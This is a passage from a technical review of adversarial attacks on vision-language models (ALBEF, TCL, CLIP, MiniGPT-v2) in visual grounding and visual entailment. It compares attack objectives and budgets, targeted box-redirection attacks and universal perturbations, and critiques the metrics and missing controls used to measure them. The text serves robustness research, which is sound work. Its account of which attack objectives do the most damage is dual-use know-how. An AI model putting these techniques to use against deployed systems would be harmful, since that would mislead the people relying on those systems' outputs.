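The researchers also report accuracy at stricter thresholds. In the earlier example, a box can be up to 66 pixels too far right and still count as correct at 0.5. The limit is 28 pixels at 0.75 and 10 pixels at 0.9. The last column of the table gives accuracy at 0.5 for small objects, whose boxes have an area below 128 × 128 pixels.

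| Model | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 0.9 | Small objects, at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM-Grounding | 81.70 | 70.77 | 48.35 | 75.06 |
| ONE-PEACE | 70.82 | 60.09 | 36.12 | 22.18 |
| Lenna | 65.90 | 58.55 | 45.58 | 31.02 |
| Shikra-7b | 65.06 | 39.62 | 10.45 | 43.91 |
| GPT-4V | 9.91 | 1.19 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Lenna and Shikra are about equally accurate at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but Lenna's boxes fit far better. At a threshold of 0.9, Lenna is only three points behind CogVLM-Grounding. ONE-PEACE scores almost as well as CogVLM-Grounding on RefCOCO but finds fewer than a quarter of the small objects. GPT-4V could describe an object that someone had circled but hardly ever gave a correct box for its own descriptions.

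It is less clear that Ref-L4 tests the understanding of long descriptions. One example describes an eraser by its colour, its shape, the bear and word printed on it, its plastic cover and its position in the bottom right corner. A model could probably find the eraser from one or two of these details. The lower scores may be due more to small objects, crowded scenes and unfamiliar categories than to long descriptions. The models did better on images from COCO than on those from Objects365, which the researchers attribute partly to most of the models having been trained on RefCOCO data.

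### Small losses from a retrieval attack

Attack studies on ALBEF and similar models use RefCOCO+. Lu and colleagues took images that they had altered to disrupt retrieval, with a budget of 2/255, and gave them to the copy of ALBEF used for grounding. The phrases stayed the same. Accuracy fell only slightly:

| Set | Clean | Under Co-Attack | Under SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| val | 58.46 | 54.26 | 53.55 |
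| testA | 65.89 | 61.80 | 61.19 |
| testB | 46.25 | 43.81 | 43.71 |

SGA lowers the scores by 4.9, 4.7 and 2.5 points. Its drops are larger than Co-Attack's by less than one point on every split, and by 0.1 points on testB. In text retrieval, when SGA has full access to the model, it makes ALBEF get wrong 97 per cent of the queries it had answered correctly.

These results could mean that grounding is hard to disrupt, or that the attack was a poor fit for the task. An analysis by Zhang and colleagues supports the second explanation. They attacked ALBEF's grounding with full access, also at 2/255, and compared different objectives. For changes to the image alone, to one word of the phrase alone, and to both, their "attack success rates" were:

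| Altered | Embeddings that the attack disrupts | val | testA | testB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | whole-picture embedding | 5.31 | 6.00 | 3.50 |
| Image | all embeddings from the image encoder | 12.03 | 12.55 | 10.04 |
| Image | all embeddings from the fused encoder | 15.97 | 16.59 | 11.94 |
| Phrase | all embeddings from the fused encoder | 9.82 | 10.79 | 6.81 |
| Both | all embeddings from the fused encoder | 19.21 | 22.33 | 13.99 |

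In visual grounding, attacking only the whole-picture embedding does less than half the damage of attacking all the image encoder's embeddings, which include one for each patch. The gap is much smaller in text retrieval on Flickr30K, at 48.7 compared with 59.2. Retrieval begins by comparing whole-picture embeddings with captions, while the heat map used for grounding depends on individual patches.

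SGA's objective uses only the whole-image embedding, and the score drops it causes are close to those in the first row of the table. Its small effect on grounding is therefore weak evidence that ALBEF's grounding is robust. An attack with the same budget but a better objective lowers scores about three times as much by changing the image alone.

That comparison assumes that the figures from Zhang and colleagues are score drops in points, as their retrieval figures appear to be. They can't be error rates, because ALBEF gets 41.54 per cent of the validation phrases wrong even without an attack. Altering both inputs lowers validation accuracy from 58.46 to 39.25 per cent if the figures are drops in points, but only to 47.23 per cent if they are relative drops. The comparison between rows holds under either reading.

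If the figures are score drops, attacking both inputs lowers ALBEF's score by 22 points on testA (people) and 14 on testB (other objects). But ALBEF's clean score is much higher on testA. As shares of the clean score, the losses are 34 and 30 per cent, so the difference between people and other objects mostly disappears.

The figures for altering both inputs come from a preliminary analysis in which Zhang and colleagues changed the image and phrase independently. They are not results for Co-Attack, although the same paper introduced it. For Co-Attack, the paper shows heat maps from one grounding example. Independent changes shifted the heat map slightly but left much of it on the right object, while Co-Attack moved it to other regions.

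### Counting boxes that move

Ren and colleagues report much higher rates on the same dataset, but they count something else. An attack succeeds if the box that ALBEF chooses for the altered picture and phrase has an IoU below 0.5 with the box it chose for the originals. The annotator's box plays no part. They computed the attacks on CLIP with a retrieval objective, changing the picture by up to 2/255 and replacing one word of the phrase. The success rates, in per cent, appear below with ALBEF's clean error rate, which follows from its accuracy:

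| Attack, computed on CLIP-ViT | val | testA | testB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 54.92 | 50.00 | 61.08 |
| DRA | 55.12 | 49.56 | 61.01 |
| SA-AET | 55.04 | 49.63 | 61.61 |
| SimVLA | 56.93 | 52.83 | 61.61 |
| ALBEF's errors without an attack | 41.54 | 34.11 | 53.75 |

This measure also counts examples that the model got wrong before the attack. For example, ALBEF might pick the running dog when the correct answer is the sleeping one. If the attack moves the box to the woman, it counts as a success, although accuracy stays the same. If the attack moves the box to the sleeping dog, it also counts as a success, even though it has corrected the answer.

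The rates are highest on testB, where ALBEF makes the most errors, and lowest on testA, where it makes the fewest. A likely reason is that ALBEF's wrong choices are often close decisions between several boxes, so a small change can make it choose a different box. The other two studies, by contrast, report the least damage on testB.

We can infer almost nothing about accuracy from a success rate of 56.93 per cent. If every box that moved had been right before and was wrong afterwards, validation accuracy would fall from 58.46 to about 1.5 per cent. If the attack moved every wrong box to the right object and the remaining changes made right answers wrong, accuracy would rise to about 85 per cent. Neither extreme is realistic, but both are consistent with the success rate.

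The measure and accuracy can also give different results when the original answer was right. In the earlier example, a box 60 pixels too far right counts as correct and a box 70 pixels too far right counts as wrong. The IoU between those two boxes is 0.90, so an attack that moved the model's answer from the first to the second would make a right answer wrong without counting as successful. Conversely, boxes 60 pixels too far left and 60 pixels too far right are both correct, but the IoU between them is only 0.25, so a move from one to the other would count as a successful attack even though the answer stayed right. With ALBEF, such cases require the detector to propose overlapping boxes for the same object.

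The success rates in grounding also hardly distinguish the attacks. In text retrieval at R@1, SimVLA computed on CLIP-ViT succeeds against ALBEF 22.00 per cent of the time and SGA 12.41 per cent, but in grounding on the validation set their rates differ by only two points. With CLIP-CNN as the surrogate, the grounding rates of the four attacks are within 1.6 points of one another on every set, and SimVLA has the lowest rate on testB.

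All the attacks replace one word in a phrase of three or four, and this may therefore matter more than their differences. The new word may also change which object the phrase describes. Pixel changes computed on CLIP have little effect on ALBEF in retrieval, so most of the moved boxes probably result from the new word. A useful comparison would be the share of boxes that move after a harmless rewording, such as replacing "sofa" with "couch".

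The criterion has one advantage in that it needs no labels. The errors in a quarter of RefCOCO+'s labels therefore don't affect it, though they do affect a score drop. Researchers could keep this advantage and still make the result interpretable by reporting accuracy before and after the attack and counting moved boxes separately for initially right and initially wrong answers.

### Attacks on models that write boxes

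An attack can change ALBEF's heat map, but ALBEF can still only choose among the boxes that the detector proposed. Li and colleagues used ready-made proposals, so the detector probably never processed the altered pictures. If so, the results don't show whether the detector is also vulnerable.

A model that writes coordinates has no such protection. Gao and colleagues attacked the version of MiniGPT-v2 with 7 billion parameters in two ways, changing only the picture. One attack pushes the image encoder's output away from its output for the original picture, with no reference to any phrase or box. The other lowers the probability that the model writes the coordinates of the annotator's box. On RefCOCO+, accuracy at 0.5 fell as follows:

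| | val | testA | testB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.22 | 82.57 | 70.30 |
| Attack on the coordinates | 36.18 | 42.42 | 28.65 |
| Attack on the image embeddings | 21.86 | 27.78 | 12.64 |

Averaged over all eight validation and test sets of the three datasets, the attack on the embeddings lowered accuracy from 81.15 to 23.24 per cent. The attack on the coordinates lowered it to 38.90 per cent, judging by the individual results. (The paper's text gives 33.90, apparently a slip.)

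It seems odd that the attack aimed at the boxes does less damage to them. Gao and colleagues suggest that it mainly disrupts how the model generates text, while grounding relies more on the image. The scoring rule may also contribute, because the attack only has to make the exact coordinates improbable. A box that is five pixels off meets that objective, but its IoU with the annotator's box is still far above 0.5.

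They also ran two targeted attacks. The first was meant to make the model give the same box for every phrase, in the top left corner of the picture and covering 4 per cent of its area. It raised the share of answers that matched this box, with an IoU above 0.5, from 0.13 to 61.84 per cent on average. The second was meant to swap the objects in a picture so that, for example, the phrase for the woman gets the dog's box and the phrase for the dog gets the next object's. Its success rate was 30.14 per cent, compared with 8.89 per cent without an attack. It makes sense that this baseline is higher than the first attack's, because objects in a photograph often overlap and the model sometimes confuses them anyway.

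Targeted success rates understate the total damage, since an answer that misses the attacker's box may still be wrong. But they measure how often an attacker can choose where the model points, which tests on ALBEF can't. If a program clicks or grasps wherever the model points, such an attacker could choose where it acts, not just cause random errors.

These results don't establish that models that write boxes are more fragile than ALBEF. MiniGPT-v2 lost 71 per cent of its clean score on the RefCOCO+ validation set, while ALBEF lost 27 per cent under the strongest image-only attack in the table above, if the table's figures are score drops. But Gao and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps, compared with 2/255 and 10 steps in the ALBEF studies, and the larger budget could account for the whole difference. A fair comparison would attack both models at the same budget, with full access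 and an objective suited to each, and run ALBEF's detector on the altered pictures.

For both ALBEF and MiniGPT-v2, an attacker can do a lot of damage by disrupting the image encoder's output, without knowing the right box. The encoder remains a weak point in later chat models. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), randomly transforming the picture before the model processes it can restore much of the performance lost to such attacks. This defence is harder to use for grounding than for captioning. If a transformation crops or shifts the picture, the program has to convert the coordinates back. If it cuts off part of the object, even a correct answer may no longer fit the annotator's box.

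## Visual entailment, and attacks measured on it

In visual entailment, a model judges whether a sentence follows from a picture (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the task and its standard dataset, SNLI-VE.

For the beach photograph, the label is entailment for "Two dogs are on a beach", contradiction for "Both dogs are asleep" and neutral for "The dogs are brothers". A model can't tell these sentences apart just by detecting dogs, since all three mention them.

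### From captions to pictures

SNLI-VE is built from SNLI, a large text-only dataset whose premises are Flickr30K captions. According to *Visually Grounded Generation of Entailments from Premises* (2019), crowd workers saw a caption without its picture and wrote sentences that were true, false or possibly true given the caption. Xie and colleagues replaced each caption with the picture it described and kept the sentence and its label. They left out pairs for which no majority of annotators had agreed on a label.

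They also had to re-split the data, because SNLI's own split would have put all the validation and test pictures in the training set too. The new training set has 529,527 pairs. The test set has 17,901 pairs about 1,000 pictures, with the three labels almost equally common.

Entailment and contradiction labels usually stay correct when a picture replaces its caption. If the caption is true of the picture, anything that follows from the caption is also true of the picture, and anything that contradicts it is false. But "neutral" only means that the sentence could be true or false given the caption, and the picture may show which it is. For example, given the caption "A woman throws a ball for a dog", the sentences "The woman is wearing a red coat" and "They are in a forest" are both neutral. For the beach photograph, the correct labels are entailment for the coat and contradiction for the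 forest.

### Correcting the neutral labels

Many neutral labels are wrong. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) checked 150 neutral pairs from the test set and disagreed with 30.6 per cent of the labels. It cites an earlier check of 171 pairs that found about the same rate and put the error rate for the other two labels below 1 per cent. Roughly one label in ten across the dataset is therefore wrong, so a model that judged every pair correctly would score only about 90 per cent.

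To correct the errors, the researchers collected three new labels for each neutral pair in the validation and test sets and had workers justify each choice in writing. The researchers dropped the roughly 5 per cent of pairs that received three different labels. Only 62 per cent of the originally neutral pairs stayed neutral, while 21 per cent became contradictions and 17 per cent entailments.

In a new sample of 150 pairs, the error rate fell to 12 per cent. Twelve of the 18 remaining disagreements were about ambiguous pairs, where people differ over matters such as whether a face looks angry, whether a sign is ugly, or how many people make a place crowded. When three of the researchers labelled 100 random pairs independently, all three agreed on only 54.

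The correction hardly changed the score of BUTD, an older model designed for answering questions about pictures. Its accuracy was 73.02 per cent on the original test labels and 73.18 per cent on the corrected ones. This small difference doesn't show that the errors are harmless. The second figure is a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the three labels, because the corrected set has fewer neutral pairs. BUTD was also trained on data in which nearly a third of the neutral labels were still wrong.

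An updated version of the dataset, described in *e-ViL* (2021), changed 39 per cent of the neutral labels and cleaned the training set. The researchers used a text entailment model to compare the sentence in each neutral training pair with all five captions of the picture, and removed the pair if the captions together strongly indicated another label.

### What the sentence alone gives away

Another fault of SNLI-VE, inherited from SNLI, is that a model can often choose the right label without seeing the picture. Xie and colleagues trained a model on the sentences alone, and it labelled 66.71 per cent of the test set correctly, twice the rate of guessing. Workers asked to write a false sentence apparently word it differently from a true one, and a model can learn the difference.

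The best model in the same study used the picture too and reached 71.16 per cent, only 4.5 points more. Another system captioned the picture, compared the caption with the sentence, and scored 67.67 per cent. The caption probably left out the details that the sentence was about. A score of about 70 per cent on SNLI-VE is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about pictures.

Pretrained models do better. In a chart by Fang and colleagues, ALBEF and TCL are about 80 per cent accurate on unaltered inputs. Because one label in ten is wrong, some of the answers counted as errors are probably correct.

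### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the task, and no other dataset has clearly replaced SNLI-VE. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) calls SNLI-VE the most common dataset for it, but mostly uses the corrected e-SNLI-VE, which has more than 430,000 pairs. *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025) describes a smaller alternative, SICK-VTE, with 2,899 pairs about 488 pictures. Its sentences come from captions transformed by rules, and it also has Dutch and Japanese versions. It has no neutral pairs, so it can't test whether a model recognizes when a picture neither supports nor contradicts a sentence.

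Researchers now also use it to test multimodal chat models with multiple-choice questions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models this way, with 2 to 27 billion parameters and no training on the task. The test used 225 pairs labelled neutral in SNLI, chosen so that the corrected labels for the pictures were spread evenly over the three options. Five people relabelled each sentence, first with the caption and later with the picture.

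The models matched the majority label for the picture in only 45 to 62 per cent of cases. These scores can't be compared with ALBEF's 80 per cent, because the pairs come from the most error-prone part of the dataset and ALBEF had trained on the task. The results for each label are more informative:

| Majority label for the picture | Lowest accuracy among the 13 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 80.7% | 100% |
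| Neutral | 42.0% | 84.0% |
| Contradiction | 3.8% | 41.8% |

The models are good at confirming a sentence but bad at rejecting one. Part of their weakness comes from using pictures. On pairs that people judged neutral from the picture, every model scored 12 to 42 points lower with the picture than with the caption.

People found these pairs difficult as well. The majority label changed for 51.1 per cent of the sentences when the picture replaced the caption, but the picture didn't make people agree more. All five people chose the same label for 105 of the 225 captions and for 92 of the pictures. For another 46 pictures, they split three to two. If an attack moves a model's answer from the label three people chose to the label the other two chose, it is hard to call that a clear failure by the model.

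### Three attacks with three measures

Published results for attacks on visual entailment cover mainly ALBEF and TCL. The attacks below all replace one word of the sentence and alter the picture, but little else about them is the same:

| Attack | Computed on | Image budget | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | the model under test | 2/255 | "attack success rate", not defined | 79.27% on ALBEF, 76.43% on TCL |
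| SimVLA | CLIP, for retrieval | 2/255 | share of labels that change | 38 to 39% on both models |
| C-PGC | ALBEF or TCL | 12/255 | average accuracy | falls by nearly 20 points |

Zhang and colleagues evaluated Co-Attack only on test pairs labelled entailment, of which the full test set has 5,973. Few entailment labels are wrong, so this selection avoids most of the dataset's errors, but it also means that the success rate covers only attacks on entailment pairs.

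Suppose a test has 100 pairs for each of the three labels, and a model gets 80 of each 100 right. After an attack, it answers "neutral" to everything. It loses all 80 of its right answers on the entailment pairs, or 100 per cent. Across all 300 pairs, it loses 160 of its 240 right answers, or 67 per cent, but it still gets a third of the pairs right because it now labels all 100 neutral pairs correctly.

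An attack could cause this by making the picture uninformative to the model, which removes the evidence for any sentence. Answering "contradiction", as if the beach were empty, would be a worse failure than answering "neutral", but on entailment pairs each counts equally as a successful attack. Counting the two answers separately would show which failure occurred.

Testing only on entailment pairs also leaves out attacks that change a model's answer from "contradiction" or "neutral" to "entailment". Someone could use such an attack to make a program that checks claims against photographs accept a false claim. These attacks could be harder or easier than attacks away from entailment. The chat models that Riedler and colleagues tested already fail to reject most false sentences without any attack, which suggests that attacks towards entailment might be easy, at least on models of that kind.

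The undefined measure adds to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues' retrieval figures are probably score drops, but their entailment figures could also be shares of right answers lost or error rates. They give no clean accuracy for the entailment pairs. If it were 85 per cent for ALBEF, a rate of 79.27 would mean that accuracy fell to about 6 per cent if the rate is a score drop, 18 per cent if it is the share of right answers lost (and no wrong answers became right), or 21 per cent if it is an error rate. The attack does great damage under any of these readings, but a comparison with another paper's rate could easily be off by ten points or more.

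### Why the combined embedding is the better target

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attacks on the separate and combined embeddings also covered TCL. With full access to the model, the success rates in entailment, in per cent, were:

| Altered | ALBEF, separate | ALBEF, combined | TCL, separate | TCL, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 20.74 | 33.17 | 27.20 | 37.23 |
| Picture | 31.78 | 42.28 | 18.98 | 32.91 |
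| Both | 39.53 | 52.72 | 36.60 | 49.92 |

Attacking the combined embedding works better in every row, by 10 to 14 points. Retrieval showed no such gap, because its shortlist depends on the separate embeddings. The entailment classifier uses those only indirectly, through the fused encoder's summary of the picture and sentence together. An attack can therefore move the image embeddings a long way in directions that have little effect on that summary, without changing the label.

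The combined embedding is still an indirect target, because it too can move without crossing the boundary between two labels. The rates of 79.27 and 76.43 per cent for Co-Attack come from a further comparison, in which the attacks lowered the classifier's score for the right label:

| Attack on the label scores | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only (PGD) | 77.30 | 72.47 |
| Picture and sentence, independently | 70.57 | 66.46 |
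| Picture and sentence, coordinated (Co-Attack) | 79.27 | 76.43 |

Altering the picture alone is more effective here than altering both inputs independently. This is an exception to Zhang and colleagues' general finding that attacks on both inputs are stronger. They explain such conflicts by the direction in which each change moves the embedding. If two changes each move it by a distance of 1, at an angle $\beta$ to each other, the total distance is

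$$2\cos(\beta/2)$$

If the image and text changes are equally large, their combined change is 1.73 times as large as either one when the angle between them is 60 degrees. At 120 degrees, the combined change is only as large as either one alone, and at larger angles it is smaller. On SNLI-VE, the angles ranged from 0 to 180 degrees when the two changes were made independently, while Co-Attack kept them mostly below 90.

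Coordination therefore fixes a problem caused by altering the sentence. Co-Attack gains only 2 points on ALBEF and 4 on TCL over attacking the picture alone. An attacker who has full access to the model but can't edit the sentence would therefore do almost as well.

### Transfer from CLIP

Ren and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who has access only to CLIP and doesn't know that the task is entailment. They altered pictures and sentences with the usual retrieval objective, then gave them to the copies of ALBEF and TCL fine-tuned for entailment. The test used 2,000 pairs from SNLI-VE, and an attack succeeded if the model's label changed. The success rates, in per cent, were:

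| Attack | CLIP-ViT to ALBEF | CLIP-ViT to TCL | CLIP-CNN to ALBEF | CLIP-CNN to TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.97 | 33.32 | 32.72 | 33.42 |
| DRA | 32.70 | 33.77 | 32.52 | 33.72 |
| SA-AET | 33.17 | 34.02 | 32.37 | 33.67 |
| SimVLA | 38.97 | 38.67 | 39.07 | 38.12 |

(Ren and colleagues' text gives 39.07 as the rate from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, but their table lists it under CLIP-CNN.)

With 2,000 pairs, each rate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±2 points, so SimVLA's lead of 4 to 7 points is probably real. The three earlier methods are too close to rank, although SA-AET and DRA were meant to improve on SGA.

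The rates also hardly depend on which version of CLIP the attack used or which model it was tested on. In retrieval, word replacements typically showed this pattern and pixel changes did not, so the replaced word probably causes most of the label changes here. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this: replacing one word with full access to ALBEF or TCL succeeded in 21 to 37 per cent of cases, though they may have measured success differently. SimVLA's advantage would then come mainly from how it chooses the word. Running each attack on the sentences alone, with the images unchanged, would test this.

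As in grounding, the share of answers changed is a poor measure of accuracy. If ALBEF got 80 per cent of the pairs right beforehand and an attack changed 39 per cent of its answers, its accuracy afterwards could be anywhere from 41 to 81 per cent. The upper end is unrealistic, but the true figure could be well above 41. For the same reason, Co-Attack's 79 per cent and SimVLA's 39 per cent aren't evidence that transfer halves the effect of an attack.

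### One pattern and one word for every pair

Fang and colleagues trained their universal attack, C-PGC, on the images and sentences in SNLI-VE's training set and tested it on new pairs. They report that it lowers average accuracy on the new pairs by "nearly 20%", but they show the individual results only in a bar chart. They apparently didn't test only entailment pairs, since their examples include pairs that were neutral or contradictory before the attack.

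The figure is probably a fall in percentage points, from about 80 to just over 60 per cent. If it is a relative drop, accuracy falls to about 64 per cent. Either result is below the 66.71 per cent that Xie and colleagues' model reached without any picture. The attack could push accuracy this low because it also alters the sentence, and may remove the wording that gives the label away.

Fang and colleagues present the result for reference only, because of the label errors that Do and colleagues found. These errors can make the fall in accuracy smaller than the real damage from an attack. Suppose a sentence is true of its picture but is wrongly labeled "neutral". A model that correctly answers "entailment" is marked wrong. If an attack changes that answer to "neutral", it is marked right, which offsets a loss elsewhere.

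The replacement word has the opposite effect. In Fang and colleagues' examples, the replacement is "getting", so "A superhero is riding a horse" becomes "A superhero is getting a horse", and "Five men are dressed as pumpkins" becomes "Five men are getting as pumpkins". The sentences' meanings change but their labels stay the same, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable.

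## When the scores mislead about robustness

A model's score can fall under attack even when its new answers are acceptable, so a drop doesn't always show fragility. A small drop shows robustness only if the attack was strong enough to test the model. In many published results, either the answers or the attack's strength went unchecked.

### When a new word changes what is true

Text attacks are usually allowed to replace one word, and researchers keep the original label for the altered sentence. In the example that opens the Co-Attack paper, Zhang and colleagues turn "a human playing guitar" into "a human playing scoring". They describe such replacements as "semantic-consistent", but the new sentence doesn't mention a guitar and hardly means anything. According to Ren and colleagues, earlier studies limited the number of replaced words but not their meaning. Ren and colleagues' own attack,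 SimVLA, follows the same rule.

Most of these attacks take their candidate words from BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to predict words that fit a gap in the sentence. Opposites often fit equally well. For example, Liu and colleagues note that when the verb between "I" and "you" is hidden, the model may predict "love" or "hate".

The attack then keeps the candidate that gives the caption the lowest similarity to its picture on the surrogate, which favours false captions. If the candidates for "dog" are "puppy" and "horse", a good surrogate will give the caption with "horse" a lower similarity to a photograph of a dog, so the attack will use "horse". SimVLA also replaces the word that most affects this similarity, which is likely to be the most informative word about the picture.

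When an attack changes a sentence's meaning by replacing a word, a model that responds correctly to the new word counts as fooled. In image retrieval, if the new word is "horse", the model should retrieve a picture of a horse. In entailment, Co-Attack's test used only pairs whose sentence follows from the picture. If "A man carries a surfboard" becomes "A man carries a towel", the correct label changes, and a model that changes its answer accordingly adds to the attack's success rate.

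How much this matters depends on how many altered captions still describe their pictures. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of captions, and people find that a share $c$ no longer fit. The success rate on the captions that still fit must then lie between

$$\max\left(0,\frac{s-c}{1-c}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\min\left(1,\frac{s}{1-c}\right)$$

In image retrieval at R@1, BERT-Attack computed on ALBEF succeeds against CLIP-ViT 43.20 per cent of the time. If the attack changed 30 per cent of the captions so much that they no longer described their images, its success rate on the rest would be between 19 and 62 per cent. That rate would probably be below 43 per cent, because captions that don't describe their images should fail to retrieve them more often than captions that do.

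People could estimate $c$ by looking at a few hundred pictures and judging whether each altered caption is true. They should also judge some original captions and some captions of other pictures, to show how reliable their judgments are. The human judges in Yin and colleagues' study of VLATTACK assessed only the model's answers, so their verdicts don't show whether the altered question kept its meaning.

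### High similarity between the old and new words

As an automatic check, Ren and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each original word and its replacement, and found averages of 0.942 for SGA, 0.943 for both DRA and SA-AET, and 0.951 for SimVLA. They present these values as evidence that the attacks are about equally hard to notice.

These high values don't mean much because the paper doesn't report the similarity of unrelated words. In many embedding spaces all vectors share a large common component, so even "guitar" and "Tuesday" can have a high cosine similarity. If unrelated words averaged 0.90 in the space that Ren and colleagues used, 0.942 would be only 42 per cent of the way from unrelated to identical. If they averaged 0.30, it would be 92 per cent.

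Even a properly scaled similarity would measure the wrong thing, because two words can be closely related, like "dog" and "cat" or "left" and "right", when only one is true of the picture. The average similarity can also be high when a minority of replacements reverse the meaning.

Liu and colleagues' attack, HQA-VLAttack, has a better safeguard. It looks for synonyms in counter-fitted word embeddings, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. But it still uses BERT-Attack to find candidates for words missing from that vocabulary, and it still picks the candidate that matches the picture worst.

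HQA-VLAttack is about as successful as SimVLA in text retrieval when transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT. If its word replacements preserve meaning, false captions can't fully explain high success rates. But the two attacks also alter images differently, so having people check HQA-VLAttack's captions would be more informative than this comparison.

### What happens when the attacked word is removed

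Ren and colleagues' two text defences replace the attacked word with a random string or delete it, which gives some idea of how much damage comes from the new word itself. The researchers say that these defences precisely eliminate the adverse effects of the adversarial words.

But SGA's success rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT falls only slightly under either defence, and DRA's falls only from 36.69 to 34.60 per cent when a random string replaces the word. (Ren and colleagues' table labels both defences "Substitution", but the second is presumably deletion.)

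The table below converts SGA's rates into counts, using the 815 pictures that CLIP-ViT apparently matched correctly before the attack. The first row uses a separate test by Lu and colleagues, which paired SGA's altered pictures with unaltered captions.

| Captions, with pictures altered by SGA | Correct matches lost, out of 815 |
|---|---|
| Original captions | 89 |
| Attacked word deleted | 227 |
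| Attacked word replaced by a random string | 247 |
| Attacked word replaced by SGA's choice | 264 |

Deleting the word breaks at least 138 matches that survive when only the pictures are altered. Replacing it with SGA's chosen word breaks a net 37 more. The split is approximate because the first row comes from another study, but more than half of SGA's losses seem to come from removing the original word, regardless of what replaces it.

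If an attack removes a word needed to identify the right picture, a model that then fails to retrieve it isn't necessarily fragile, since a person might not find the picture without that word either. Less detailed captions also fit more pictures that the dataset doesn't label as matches, and these unlabelled matches are already common.

Ren and colleagues also tested two image defences: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction, which rounds colours to fewer levels. SGA's rate rose slightly, from 32.39 per cent to 32.64 and 33.01 respectively, while SimVLA's fell from 52.52 to 49.69 and 50.67. Ren and colleagues suggest that pixel distortions matter less because the models rely on the match in meaning between text and image.

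The small effect of JPEG compression on SGA's success rate doesn't show whether compression removes the perturbation. An attack on the text alone already succeeds 29.20 per cent of the time on this pair of models, so even a defence that restored every picture perfectly would leave most of SGA's success rate intact.

### Missing controls

To find out how much of the damage depends on the attack's calculations, researchers need to compare it with simpler changes to the same inputs:

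| Change | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Delete the attacked word and leave the picture alone | the cost of the missing information |
| Delete a word chosen at random | how much the choice of position adds |
| Put a random word in the attacked position | the cost of any wrong word |
| Put a synonym chosen by a person in that position | sensitivity to harmless rewording |
| Add random noise of the same size to the picture | sensitivity to noise in general |

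Replacing a word with a synonym is the fairest test of robustness to text changes, because the right answer stays the same. If deleting the word lowers the score as much as the attack does, the attack works mainly by finding the important word. If replacing it with a random word lowers the score just as much, the search for a replacement contributes nothing.

A noise control at 2/255 would shift each colour value up or down by two steps at random. The noisy pictures should also go through every later processing step, including resizing. In Ren and colleagues' tests, image attacks computed on ALBEF and TCL succeed against CLIP-ViT 8.34 and 7.24 per cent of the time in text retrieval, while one computed on CLIP-CNN succeeds only 0.74 per cent of the time. Pictures from ALBEF and TCL have to be shrunk for CLIP-ViT, but pictures from CLIP-CNN don't, so resizing may cause some of the lost matches.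 Another possible explanation is that ALBEF, TCL and CLIP-ViT all use the same type of vision transformer. Adding random noise at ALBEF's resolution and then shrinking the pictures would help to separate the two explanations.

This control is needed more at 12/255, the budget of the universal attacks. Fang and colleagues tested ETU, which alters only images, with five surrogates. Its success rate against CLIP-ViT in image retrieval was between 39.2 and 40.6 per cent with all five. In the ETU paper, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from Co-Attack's), patterns computed on ALBEF, TCL and another version of CLIP succeeded between 17.4 and 18.0 per cent of the time against what is probably the same model.

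Within each study, the choice of surrogate makes almost no difference to the results, but the results differ between the two studies by a factor of more than two. General sensitivity to strong noise, combined with differences in image processing between the studies, could produce this pattern. The baselines in ETU's paper are other computed perturbations, so they don't show how many matches random noise at 12/255 would break.

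### Patterns scored on the pictures they were fitted to

A universal attack can also look stronger than it is when it is trained and tested on the same data. Zhang and colleagues state that they used the test sets both to train ETU's pattern and to test it, following earlier research. This was harmless for most earlier attacks, which computed a new perturbation for each picture, but Zhang and colleagues claim that ETU's pattern works on pictures it wasn't trained on.

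A pattern could realistically overfit to the test images and be less effective on others. For CLIP, a pattern has about 150,000 adjustable values, while Flickr30K's test set has only 1,000 images, so the pattern could fit peculiarities of those images.

ETU's results on COCO show that this isn't the whole story. With a pattern fitted to Flickr30K on CLIP's ViT-B/16 version, the success rates in text retrieval at R@1 were:

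| Target | Flickr30K (also used for fitting) | COCO (new pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 88.47 | 93.55 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 56.83 | 78.55 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.58 | 45.14 |
| ALBEF | 13.14 | 32.43 |
| TCL | 18.55 | 34.02 |

The pattern works on pictures outside the set it was fitted to. Overlap may still have affected the Flickr30K figures, even though the rates on COCO are higher. COCO's gallery is five times as large, so a correct match has more competitors and is easier to displace.

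Fang and colleagues' attack, C-PGC, avoids the overlap. They trained it on 30,000 images from each dataset's training set and tested it on separate images. They also trained it on each dataset and tested it on the other. The averages below cover six models, each attacked with a pattern and word computed on that same model, in text retrieval at R@1:

| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
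|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | 89.3 | 84.5 |
| COCO | 96.2 | 94.6 |

The attack loses 4.8 points on Flickr30K and 1.5 on COCO when applied to a different collection. This is good evidence that a universal attack can generalize, but both datasets consist of everyday photographs with short captions, so medical images or screenshots would be a harder test.

Fang and colleagues' tests of ETU also give a rough idea of the effect of overlap. With full access to the model, ETU's text retrieval rates on Flickr30K in the two papers were 88.47 and 84.14 per cent for CLIP-ViT, 83.0 and 78.01 for ALBEF, and 94.1 and 90.48 for TCL. Fang and colleagues' figure, the second in each pair, is four or five points lower. Overlap could explain the difference if they trained ETU on separate images, as they did their own attack, but so could other differences in set-up. Fitting the pattern to half of the test pictures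 and comparing its success on the two halves would test this directly.

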